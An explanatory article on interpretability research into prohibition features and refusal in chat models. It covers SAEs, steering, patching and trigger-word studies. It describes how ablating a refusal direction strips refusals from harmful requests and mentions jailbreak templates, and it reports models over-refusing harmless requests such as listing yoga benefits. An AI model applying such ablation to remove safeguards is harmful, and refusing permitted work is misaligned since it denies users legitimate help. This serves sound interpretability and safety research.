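# Features for prohibition and restriction in language models, and their relation to refusal

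## How a concept inside a model could lead to a refusal

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model, and then on conversations and instructions, which produces a chat model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training on conversations also teaches the model to refuse some requests, so it will usually decline to help with a burglary. Researchers have found features inside these models, which are directions in the model's internal activity that track some property of the text. Some features track bridges, immunology or errors in computer code. A prohibition feature responds to text about what is forbidden, restricted or regulated.

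When a model has a feature for prohibition or restriction and also refuses forbidden requests, the feature's activation may be what causes the refusals. This could be true of some features and not others. Testing it requires some knowledge of where in the model a refusal is produced and what researchers can switch on and off there.

### From the request to the first word of the reply

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector by itself. Both steps add their results to the vector and leave the old contents in place. For a given token at layer l, Zhao, Huang and colleagues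 (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update in essence as

h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

This running total is the residual stream, and "activity" will mean its value, h, at a given token and layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, which matters for working out what caused what.

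Before a chat model processes a user's request, software wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. A few of these markers therefore come between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply. They have little content of their own, but attention gives them access to the whole request, and the model produces its first word from the last of them. A decision token is a token in this stretch at which a researcher can read off whether the model will refuse or answer.

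Zhao and colleagues checked how much the closing markers matter by leaving them out. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection, the refusal rate fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 Instruct 8B. So the markers carry part of the refusal, though most refusals survived without them. (A prompt with its ending cut off is also unfamiliar to the model, which could account for some of the drop.)

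### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a vector r, scaled to length 1. The dot product r·h, also called the projection of h on r, measures how much of that direction the activity h contains. It equals the sum you get by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

The most common method for finding a direction is difference-in-means, in which researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, average its activity over each set, and subtract one average from the other. In a toy model with only three numbers per token, the average might be (4, 5, 1) on requests that the model refuses and (1, 1, 1) on requests that it answers. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, built a direction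 this way from harmful and harmless requests and used it to switch refusal off and on in 13 open chat models. However, the method picks up everything that differs between the two sets. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in harm, in whether the model refuses them, and quite possibly in how much they touch on law and rules, and subtracting the averages does not separate these differences.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activity, h. It computes w·h + b, with weights w and a constant b fitted to labelled examples, and gives one answer if the result is above zero and the other if it is below. If a probe can identify texts about prohibitions, the activity contains information that distinguishes those texts, but the rest of the model may not use it.

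To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high cosine similarity between a prohibition feature and a refusal direction is a reason to suspect that the feature contributes to refusal, but does not prove that it does. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried choosing features by their similarity to a refusal direction alone. This method found features that controlled refusal in a Llama model but not in a Gemma model.

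The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a way of finding many features at once without deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. Its encoder computes how active each feature i is, and its decoder adds the features back together:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

The vector eᵢ detects the feature, dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) |dᵢ|. The first term keeps the copy ĥ close to the original h, and the second penalises the use of many features. The difference h − ĥ is the error.

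Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activity. A cause of refusal could lie in the part the features do not cover. The SAEs also lack features for some concepts, and what counts as one feature depends on the size of the SAE. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A prohibition feature should split in the same way, so a researcher who switches one off may leave similar ones active.

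### Changing the activity

Researchers can read a model's activity to see what correlates with refusal, but to learn what causes it, they change the activity while the model runs and look at the reply. In the toy model, if h = (3, 1, 2), its projection onto the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from above is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6.

Ablation removes the direction from the activity:

h′ = h − (r·h) r = (3, 1, 2) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2)

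The projection of the new vector on r is exactly zero, and whatever lay at right angles to r is untouched. Steering adds the direction with a chosen strength α. For α = 2:

h′ = h + αr = (3, 1, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 2.6, 2)

The projection rises from 2.6 to 4.6.

The arithmetic differs slightly for an SAE feature because the feature has a threshold. If its detecting and contributing directions are both r and its constant bᵢ is −1, its activation is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6. Setting that activation to zero subtracts only 1.6r, which leaves (2.04, −0.28, 2), with a projection of 1 onto r. Ablating a feature can therefore fail where ablating its direction succeeds. An ablation at a single layer can also fail because a later layer adds the same component back. Researchers can also steer a model with an SAE feature by holding ("clamping") the feature's activation at a chosen value. When Templeton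 and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Patching copies activity from one run into another. In the account of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one picks two prompts that differ in a single respect, runs the model on prompt A and saves its activity, then runs it on prompt B and overwrites the activity at a chosen place:

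h(B) ← h(A)

Patching copies the activity at one place in the model from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B. If that place matters for the difference between the prompts, the output on B moves toward the output on A. One example pairs "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" and tracks the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris". For refusal, Yeo and colleagues pair a request for the steps to build a bomb with the same request about a cake, and compare the probabilities of "I", which opens an apology, and "Here", which opens an answer. Patching keeps the activity closer to values the model produces by itself than setting it to zero does. Mean ablation, a milder form of ablation, has the same aim. It replaces a value with its average over many texts, since zero has no special meaning inside the model.

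The choice of prompts limits what activation patching can show. A prompt about a bomb and one about a cake differ in harm, legality and the expected reply, so a successful patch between them doesn't show which of these differences the patched activations represented.

### Prohibition, harm, decision and wording

Four things a model does are easy to confuse. It represents the idea of prohibition when its activity carries the information that the text concerns something forbidden. It judges a request harmful when its activity separates that request from harmless ones. It decides to refuse when the activity around the decision token determines that the reply will decline the request. It words the refusal when it produces one phrasing rather than another, such as "I'm sorry", a flat "no", or an offer of something safer. These verbs are shorthand for measurable differences in activity and don't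 imply experience or intention.

Suppose a parent pastes in a letter from a school and asks for a summary of its new phone ban. The letter is full of words like "prohibited", "must not" and "confiscate", so a feature that tracks prohibition should be strongly active. The request is harmless and the model should answer it, though the summary will contain sentences such as "pupils cannot use phones at lunch", which are worded much like a refusal. If prohibition features led directly to refusals, models would often refuse requests like this one.

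Philosophers of language make a related distinction between using words and mentioning them. The parent mentions a prohibition, but nobody has prohibited the summary. Language models have sometimes confused the two. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on statements that quote hateful or false claims in order to rebut them. GPT-4, by now an old model, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23 percent of the rebuttals of misinformation. It was more likely to go on to flag a rebuttal as hateful or false when it had made this mistake (15.8 percent, against 4.5 percent when it had not). The tasks were to classify offensive and false claims and involved no rules or refusals, so the results show only that a model can confuse talk about a thing with the thing itself.

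Other requests involve some of the four without the others. "How do I kill the lights in my room?", an example from Zhao and colleagues, contains an alarming verb but is harmless. Refusing it would be over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. A request for next week's lottery numbers is neither forbidden nor harmful, but the model should still say that it cannot supply them. Someone may also ask for help with a poisoning without mentioning law or rules. That request is plainly harmful, but the idea of prohibition need not come up.

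The word "cannot" in a reply is weak evidence about which of these is at work. Templeton and colleagues took a prompt asking how to make methamphetamine, followed by a reply containing only "I", and estimated which features pushed the model toward "cannot" as the next word. On this prompt, the feature with the largest estimated effect was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, card theft, slurs and violence, rather than one for rules or permission. They also caution against inferring much from the mere existence of a feature, since knowing about lies is different from lying. The same caution applies to a feature for bans, which need not make the model refuse.

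Wording also complicates measurement. Many experiments count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Yeo and colleagues found that this works for spotting refusals, but that the absence of such a phrase does not reliably mean the model complied. An intervention that changes only the phrasing, and not the decision, could therefore look successful. Some services also screen requests or replies with a separate content filter, whose refusals need not involve the chat model's features.

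### What could connect the feature to the refusal

A researcher might find a prohibition feature that is reliably more active when the model refuses than when it answers. Four arrangements would produce this observation.

The feature may cause refusal. If so, attention carries its activity from the residual stream at the request to the decision token, where it makes refusal more likely, perhaps through other features. Yeo and colleagues report such a chain for harm. When they suppressed features for particular kinds of harm, refusal features that depended on them weakened too.

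The prohibition feature and the refusal may share a cause. A request to buy a controlled drug could activate a harm feature that causes the refusal. The harm feature could also activate the prohibition feature, because things that texts call harmful are often illegal. The prohibition feature would then correlate with refusal without contributing to it.

The refusal may activate the prohibition feature, rather than the other way around. Once the model has written "I'm not allowed to", its reply is text about a prohibition, and a feature for prohibitions will respond to it. Averaging activity over whole conversations will therefore show a strong association, even if the feature did not cause the refusal. Measuring activity only on the tokens before the reply mostly rules this out, but at the decision token a refusal signal in a middle layer can still activate a prohibition feature in a higher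 one. Reverse causation is easier to rule out at the words of the request, because activity there cannot depend on later tokens.

The concept and the refusal may also be unrelated, and appear associated only because of the prompts chosen for the test. If the refused requests in a test set happen to quote laws and the answered ones ask for recipes, almost any feature for legal language will seem to predict refusal.

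Interventions separate these cases, at least in simple circumstances:

| Link between feature and refusal | Effect on refusals of changing the feature | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Feature causes refusal | Refusals change | The effect appears at strengths the feature reaches by itself |
| Both share a cause | None | With the shared cause held fixed, the feature stops predicting refusal |
| Feature follows from refusal | None | Changing the refusal signal changes the feature |
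| Unrelated | None | The association vanishes on a wider range of prompts |

A feature can also be linked to refusal in more than one way. Most of the association may come from a shared cause, while the feature itself also makes refusal slightly more likely.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely active

A feature is necessary for a refusal if the refusal would not happen without it, and sufficient if switching it on is enough to cause the refusal. Neither implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two small circuits, and their examples apply easily to refusal.

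Suppose a model refuses only when a prohibition feature and a harm feature are both active. Ablating either one stops the refusal, so both are necessary. But steering the prohibition feature alone on a harmless request does nothing, because the harm feature is inactive, and a researcher who tried only steering would wrongly dismiss the prohibition feature. Now suppose the model refuses when either feature is active. Steering the prohibition feature on a harmless request causes a refusal, so it is sufficient. But ablating it on a harmful request changes nothing, because the harm feature still causes the refusal, and a researcher who tried only ablation would miss the prohibition feature's role. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching in both directions. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests sufficiency, and copying in the opposite direction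 tests necessity.

Real models contain backup components, which do little until a researcher disables another component and then take over part of its work. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups replaced about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so the disabled component's effect was still visible but looked much smaller than it was. So if a model still refuses after researchers ablate a feature, the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature plays no role in refusal.

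*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate three levels of question. Association questions are about whether the activity h predicts refusal, that is, whether p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). Intervention questions are about whether setting the activity to some value h̃ changes the refusal rate, written as p(refusal | do(h := h̃)). Counterfactual questions are about whether the model would have refused a particular request, on a particular occasion, if its activity had been different. The paper places necessity at the counterfactual level, so an average over many patched prompts does not establish it. This distinction matters, but less than it would in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same model on the identical prompt with one thing changed. Researchers can still disagree about how much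 of the rest of the computation, including backups, to hold fixed in that rerun.

Noting which features are active during a refusal doesn't show which of them caused it. In one test, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, then ablated each active feature in turn. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, Sacramento. The feature for Bryant's team, the Lakers, was among the five that mattered most but ranked only 70th by activity. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and it doesn't involve refusal, but the reason for the mismatch is general. A model represents many properties of its text, including the language, topic, tone and position in a list, and any one output depends on only a small part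 of them. When a model refuses a request about illegal drugs, features for chemistry, crime, questions and the English language will all be active. A prohibition feature will very likely be active too, whether or not the refusal depends on it.

If a researcher raises a prohibition feature to ten times its natural maximum and the model starts to refuse everything, the feature can evidently cause refusals, but it may not cause the model's ordinary ones. Joshi and colleagues would call it a control handle. The direction may mix several concepts, or it may work through a route that the model does not ordinarily use. To show that the feature contributes to ordinary refusals, a researcher would need to find effects at ordinary strengths, on requests like those the model actually refuses.

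## Feature labels and trigger words

Researchers can look for a link between prohibition and refusal without directly changing a model's internal activity. They can search features that others have extracted and labelled, or change a few words of a prompt and count the refusals.

### Prohibition features in GPT-2 and Llama

Neuronpedia, a public website for the features of open models, has a page for each SAE feature that shows an automatic label, how often the feature is active, and the output words it promotes. Some of its prohibition features come from GPT-2 small, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, and others come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024. Most of these features are about outright bans, but a few, such as feature 16160, are about milder restrictions and rules.

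| Feature | Model and layer | Labels | Among the words it promotes most | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20477 | GPT-2 small, layer 0 | things not allowed or forbidden; restrictions or bans | prohibited, forbidden, banned, barred | 1 token in 4,500 |
| 16160 | GPT-2 small, layer 1 | limits, control or regulations; limits on access or rights | restricts, restricting, restriction | 1 token in 11,000 |
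| 110577 | Llama, layer 11 | "prohibition"; words and prefixes that signal prohibitions | prohibit, prohibited, prohibition, banned | 1 token in 12,500 |
| 124663 | Llama, layer 11 | "prohibited"; legal disclaimers | Unity, queryParams, Petite | 1 token in 33,000 |

Neuronpedia gives "prohibition" and the Spanish "prohibición" as examples of what activates Llama's feature 110577. The feature's output words include "banned", which suggests that it represents the meaning of those two words rather than the letters they share. The second Llama feature, 124663, is narrower. Its longer Neuronpedia label describes disclaimers that call unauthorised actions "strictly prohibited", like those companies put at the end of emails.

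The output words come from a short calculation. Every word w that the model could produce has an output vector u(w), and the feature's score for the word is

score(w) = u(w)·d

where d is the direction that the feature contributes to the residual stream. The calculation skips all the layers in between, and after layer 11 Llama has twenty more. Feature 110577 scores 0.11 for "prohibit", and its most negative score is −0.07. Feature 124663 has no such peak. Its scores run from −0.07 to 0.07, with "Unity" at the top, so it has no clear direct effect on the next word. Either it acts through later layers or it does very little once it has detected a disclaimer.

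The GPT-2 scores are much higher (3.60 for "prohibited" in feature 20477), mostly because of how GPT-2 works. Feature 20477 is computed from the vectors that enter the first layer, before attention has added information from other tokens. It therefore responds to single words and can't detect a phrase such as "you may not", although one of its labels is about phrases. GPT-2 also uses the same word vectors to represent input text and to score the next word, so almost any feature that detects "prohibited" at the input to the first layer will also promote it.

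Features in higher layers can take context into account. Neuronpedia lists a GPT-2 feature for bans and forbidden activities in layer 6 and one for restrictions or prohibitions in layer 8, out of twelve layers. Another layer 6 feature on the site promotes "nudity" and "smoking" along with "forbidden" and "prohibited", so it seems to cover things that people ban as well as the words for banning them. For a GPT-2 feature about being barred or excluded, Neuronpedia lists "allow" and "allowed" close behind "barred" among the output words. In that list, "barred" has a space in front of it and "allow" does not. GPT-2 uses tokens without a leading space to continue a word, so this "allow" is probably the second half of "disallow".

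OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to continue web pages, not to converse or decline requests, so it has no trained habit of refusing, though it can write a refusal by a character in a story. It still has prohibition features, presumably because people write a lot about bans and tracking them helps predict the next word. A model can therefore represent prohibition without refusing anything, and finding such a feature in a chat model isn't evidence that refusal training put it there. Refusal training could still have connected the Llama features to the model's replies, since a feature that already separates forbidden things from permitted ones would be useful for refusal. The catalogue pages don't show whether this happened, because they report no experiments that switch the features on or off.

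### How a feature gets its label

Language models write these labels. OpenAI devised and Johnny Lin adapted Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, which gives the labelling model each text as a list of tokens with the feature's activation beside each one. The model then describes what the active tokens have in common. EleutherAI, a research group, leaves the text whole and puts double angle brackets around the most active tokens. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, which produced the one-word Llama labels, shows the labelling model only the strongest examples, with about 24 tokens of text around each activation peak, and requires a concise answer.

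A feature's strongest examples may not be typical of it. If a feature is most active on "prohibited" in legal notices and weakly active on many other kinds of warning, the labelling model is shown only the notices, and the label omits the other warnings. Twenty-four tokens are also too few to show reliably whether a passage is a request, a refusal or a description of one. The short-label method doesn't include output words, so the prompt would have contained no evidence that feature 124663 doesn't promote "prohibited". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* adds the top ten output words to the prompt, which helps with this problem.

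Two labelling models can give the same feature different labels. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo described GPT-2's feature 11092 as a keyword for prohibition or restriction, while GPT-4o mini described it as the word "banned". The difference matters for research on refusal because a feature for one word is a poor candidate for a general concept of prohibition.

The short and long labels on Neuronpedia differ more for two Llama features. Feature 89756 has the short label "articles", but its longer label describes polite refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". Another feature has the short label "Answers/comments", but according to its longer label it responds both to disallowed requests and to the phrases that decline them. A search for refusal features would find these two only if it used the longer labels. Either feature's activity on the words of a refusal could be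 just a consequence of the refusal.

Neuronpedia warns that automatic labelling often fails. Researchers can grade a label by having a second model predict, from the label alone, where the feature will be active. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that labels for neurons, the model's own units, generally scored low on such a test, and lower in deeper layers. Even a perfect score would only show that the label predicts when the feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes intervention scoring, which measures how well one can describe the effect of changing the feature on the model's output. This method explains some features that the older scores miss, and it is more relevant to questions about refusal.

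Sometimes a label is poor because whoever wrote it lacked imagination. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, whose claims the blog thezvi discussed in October 2026, argues that many neurons look like jumbles only because observers missed their central concept. He found a neuron that was active on "pr" and on seemingly random strings of characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they were also "pr" words. Interpretability researchers seem to have been more cautious than outsiders about his broader claims, and his evidence is about neurons rather than SAE features. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss a feature because its label sounds irrelevant.

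### Speech law, musicians and soft drinks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists the top 25 features that its method selects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The first feature seems relevant to restriction. Its public label is about freedom of speech and assembly, and a second automatic method labels it "legal restrictions on speech and expression". But the next three features have labels about web links, music artists and health-conscious drinks.

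The list does not rank features by their effect on refusal. Assogba and colleagues took harmful requests and placed each one, word for word, inside a jailbreak template. For each feature they averaged the activation over the words of the plain request, did the same for those words inside the template, and subtracted the second average from the first. With D as the set of these differences over all pairs of prompts, they ranked features by

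R = |median(D)| / (standard deviation(D) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature ranks high if the template changes its activity at the words of the request by a similar amount every time. The speech feature fell from an average of 11.9 to 2.7. All 25 features fell, and 19 of them were never active inside the templates.

Twenty of the 25 features also have nearly the same average on the plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.0, whether their labels are about musicians, drinks or a programming language. If the labels were right, harmful requests would be unlikely to activate such different features so evenly. More likely, these features respond to something the plain requests have in common. That could be harm, but it could also be position, because a plain request comes near the start of the prompt and a template can push it further back. Assogba and colleagues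 examined the texts behind the music label and found that many mention dangerous behaviour or other sensitive matters, so the label may describe the setting of those texts rather than what the feature responds to.

The defence works by shifting many features together, often tens or hundreds, so its success isn't evidence that the speech feature in particular matters. The method also deliberately ignores labels when it selects features. Assogba and colleagues conclude that it remains hard to explain a model's behaviour by interpreting single features, and they suggest controlled experiments on what each one does. The list also includes soft drinks, so its first line doesn't prove that Llama refuses because of a feature for legal restrictions.

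### One added word

Changing the prompt avoids the trouble with feature labels, because a researcher knows exactly which word changed. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) marks the words in its test prompts that trigger refusals of harmless requests, and uses them to check three automatic methods for finding such words, each of which explains one prompt at a time. The first deletes parts of the prompt and records how the output changes. The second, SHAP, estimates how much each word contributes to the output by averaging its effect over many combinations of words. The third, integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input moves from a blank to the real prompt.

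In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how single words across a whole vocabulary affect refusal. "Fear" here means the amount by which a word raises refusal, not an emotion. They tested eight open chat models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Phi-4-mini. Each model answered each prompt at least ten times, and another language model judged whether each reply contained a refusal.

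They began with 99 words that cover the kinds of harm in two standard safety tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. They inserted one of these words, which had no role in the request, into each of 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused only some of the time (39 percent on average). Refusals rose by 32 percentage points when the word was at the start of the prompt, 18 when it was in the middle and 30 when it was at the end. The rise was about as large on prompts where the same model, in a separate chat, could correctly identify the word that didn't belong. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time, a word at the end raised refusals in every model, by 10 points in the smallest Qwen model and 49 in the largest.

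A later test by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the objection that the added word changes the request, and that the model refuses the new one. They appended ten of the highest-scoring words to harmless prompts, and refusals rose by 37 points. In 98.6 percent of those refusals, the reply treated the word as part of what the user wanted. So the models misread a stray word as part of the task, which is closer to confusing use with mention than to reacting automatically to unpleasant words.

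### The direction behind the words

To find what the words have in common inside the model, Zhang and colleagues paired 24 harm words with neutral words of matching length, "bomb" with "garden" for instance, and appended both words of each pair to 96 prompts. They read the activity in a late layer at two decision tokens, the last two before the reply. For prompt p and word pair w, they subtracted the neutral activity from the harm activity and split the difference into four parts:

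D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average shift over all prompts and words, A(p) is what is particular to the prompt, B(w) is what is particular to the word, and I(p, w) is the remainder. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared shift μ made up 30 percent of the squared length of the differences at the first of the two tokens, twice as much as the part particular to the word. On prompts and words that had played no part in fitting μ, the size of the shift along it predicted the rise in refusals with a rank correlation of 0.65. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.)

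At the added word itself, by contrast, 70 to 88 percent of the difference was specific to that word, and the shift barely predicted refusal, with a correlation of about 0.2. The shared, refusal-related shift emerged later, mostly from MLPs in the upper layers. A prohibition feature that is active on the word "banned" belongs to the earlier stage, so a model could have a clear, correctly labelled prohibition feature whose strength at that word hardly predicts what the model refuses.

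Zhang and colleagues then changed the activity by adding or subtracting multiples of μ, the average shift that a harm word produces. Adding 1.5μ for prompts without the extra harm word raised refusals in every model, from 4 points in Llama to 39 points in Qwen3.5-2B. Subtracting 1.5μ for prompts that contained the word lowered refusals by 9 to 28 points, undoing 41 to 92 percent of the word's effect. Half the dose had a smaller effect in the same direction in every model.

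A separate test on Qwen3.5-4B used a smaller dose. If one subtracts aμ from the harm version of a prompt and adds aμ to the neutral version, the difference between them becomes

D′ = (1 − 2a)μ + (D − μ)

At a = 0.5, the shared part disappears and everything else stays the same. Refusals of the harm version fell by 8.0 points, and refusals of the neutral version rose by 8.6. This value is well within the range of an ordinary word's effect on the model, so the direction affects refusal without an extreme intervention.

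Almost any disturbance just before the reply might change how often a model refuses, so Zhang and colleagues also tested random directions. Random directions of the same length as μ, and at right angles to it, changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points. This comparison is a little unfair, because a random direction may barely affect the model. The researchers therefore enlarged a random direction until it altered the next-word probabilities on harmless prompts as much as μ did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose. In every model, μ still lowered the refusal rate by 6 to 30 points more than the enlarged random direction did.

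μ accounts for much of the effect of an added word, but far less of the models' ordinary refusals. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6 percent of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and subtracting half of μ lowered that by only 2.9 points. Subtracting six times that amount lowered it by 21.5 points, and lowered refusals of truly toxic prompts by only 4.1 points. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates μ.

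### Words of harm and words of prohibition

Zhang and colleagues used the direction μ to score words. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and recorded how far each word moved the activity along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, while words for a literary style or tone, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", scored lowest. When they tried 40 words from across this ranking on new prompts, the top group raised refusals by 37 points and the bottom group lowered them by 17.

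The eight models' word rankings agree only moderately, though 60 words are in the top 1 percent for all eight. A word's rank also depends on the prompts used in the scan. "Meth" ranks above 98 percent of words when the prompts are harmless ones that the model tends to refuse, but above only 42 percent when they are plainly innocent.

The ranking also works on words that belong to the request. In harmless prompts that most of the models refuse, Zhang and colleagues swapped the highest-scoring word for a milder synonym, and refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they swapped a word with a score near zero. However, the synonyms may not have kept the meaning. One independent model classified only 33 percent of the rewritten prompts as still making the same request, and another classified 53 percent that way. Among the prompts that both models classified as the same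 request, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points.

Nearly all the words that Zhang and colleagues name are words for harms or taboo subjects. The relevant exception is "illegal", one of the 24 harm words behind μ. Only "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" moved the activity in a noticeably different direction from the rest of the 24. "Illegal" moved it much as the other harm words did, with a cosine similarity to μ of at least 0.82. This is limited evidence that a word about the law can affect the same signal as words about harm, because it's a single word that mostly appears in texts about crime. The paper gives no separate figures for "prohibited", "forbidden" or "banned". The scan covered the 50,000 most frequent English words, which should include all three, and the researchers are releasing the full rankings, so readers could check them there.

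Zhang and colleagues hand-picked 24 words that they expected to lower refusals, including words of authorisation, education and professional work. No group of words did so, and words of containment raised refusals by 7.5 points. If the models refused requests because they classed them as not permitted, one might expect a word of authorisation to lower refusals. The result is weak evidence against that explanation, though, since a stray word at the end of a prompt hardly counts as credible permission.

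### "Must", "ought" and "must not"

The closest experiment on the vocabulary of rules itself is about moral judgment. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked language models whether a sentence was deontic, meaning that it expresses a duty. They took 445 everyday scenarios that involved no real duty and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classed 2 percent of the scenarios as deontic without these words and 98 percent with them. Llama 3.1 70B went from 1 to 86 percent, and the 8B version from 0 to 54. Negated forms such as "must not", which state a prohibition directly, had much the same effect, with GPT-4o at 98 percent and Llama 3.1 70B at 87.

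In one sense the models were right, since a sentence with "must" does state an obligation, even if the obligation makes little sense. The added words also raised people's ratings of everyday scenarios, but less than GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The models' answers also depended on the question. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said yes to almost none of the everyday scenarios, with or without "must". Giving the models four worked examples and telling them to reason first cut the average share of everyday scenarios they classed as deontic from 88 to 28 percent.

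The models in the experiment classified sentences and had no requests to accept or decline, so the results concern judgment and may not carry over to refusal. Park and colleagues wrote 110 short scenarios in which somebody has a duty and then cannot fulfil it, and asked whether the person must still comply. Adding "must" or "ought to" to the statement of the duty made little difference to the answers. The words changed how the models classified a sentence without consistently changing what they concluded from it. If refusals work the same way, "must not" in a prompt could strongly activate a prohibition feature without changing the reply.

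## Adding and removing a refusal direction

The direction that Zhang and colleagues built from harm words accounted for only a small part of the models' ordinary refusals. Two years earlier, in 2024, Arditi and colleagues had found directions that control nearly all such refusals. Whether a direction like this is related to prohibition depends on what it was built from.

### How Arditi and colleagues chose a direction

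They tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the mean activation on 128 harmful requests, such as one for help with breaking into a secured building, and subtracted the mean on 128 harmless ones, such as one for two benefits of going to college. They computed this difference in means at every layer for each chat-template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it yields 160 candidate directions.

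They then compared the candidates on 32 further harmful requests and 32 further harmless ones. Generating and reading every reply would have been slow, so they looked at the first word instead. If P is the total probability of the words with which a model usually opens a refusal ("I" for Gemma, which tends to write "I cannot"), the score is

score = log(P / (1 − P))

A P of 0.9 gives a score of about 2.2, and a P of 0.1 gives about −2.2. The selected direction was the one whose ablation lowered the score most on harmful requests, among candidates that met two conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the score above zero on harmless requests, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on those requests nearly unchanged. The search excluded the last layers, where a direction might stop a refusal merely by blocking the word "I".

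The search picks the candidate direction that controls refusal best, so we would expect that direction to control refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested it on new requests, which guards against chance success on the requests used in the search. But the result doesn't mean that an arbitrary difference between harmful and harmless requests controls refusal.

### Effects on harmful and harmless requests

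The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten kinds of harm, including malware and privacy breaches. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction made refusals rare. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated safe fell from 97 to 15 percent.

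In the opposite test, Arditi and colleagues added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. They added it at its natural length, the average gap between the harmful and the harmless requests, so the test did not depend on an extreme strength. The models began to refuse instructions they ordinarily answer. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous, and to list present continuous verbs, saying that this would be "illegal and unethical". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the size of this effect varies, with large increases in refusal in Llama models, moderate ones in Qwen and smaller ones in Gemma.

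Gemma's reply about verbs mentions the law, although the request had nothing to do with it. The example fits two explanations. The direction may partly represent illegality, or the mention may follow from the opening "I am not able to", since replies that begin this way usually go on to give a reason, and illegality is a common reason in refusals.

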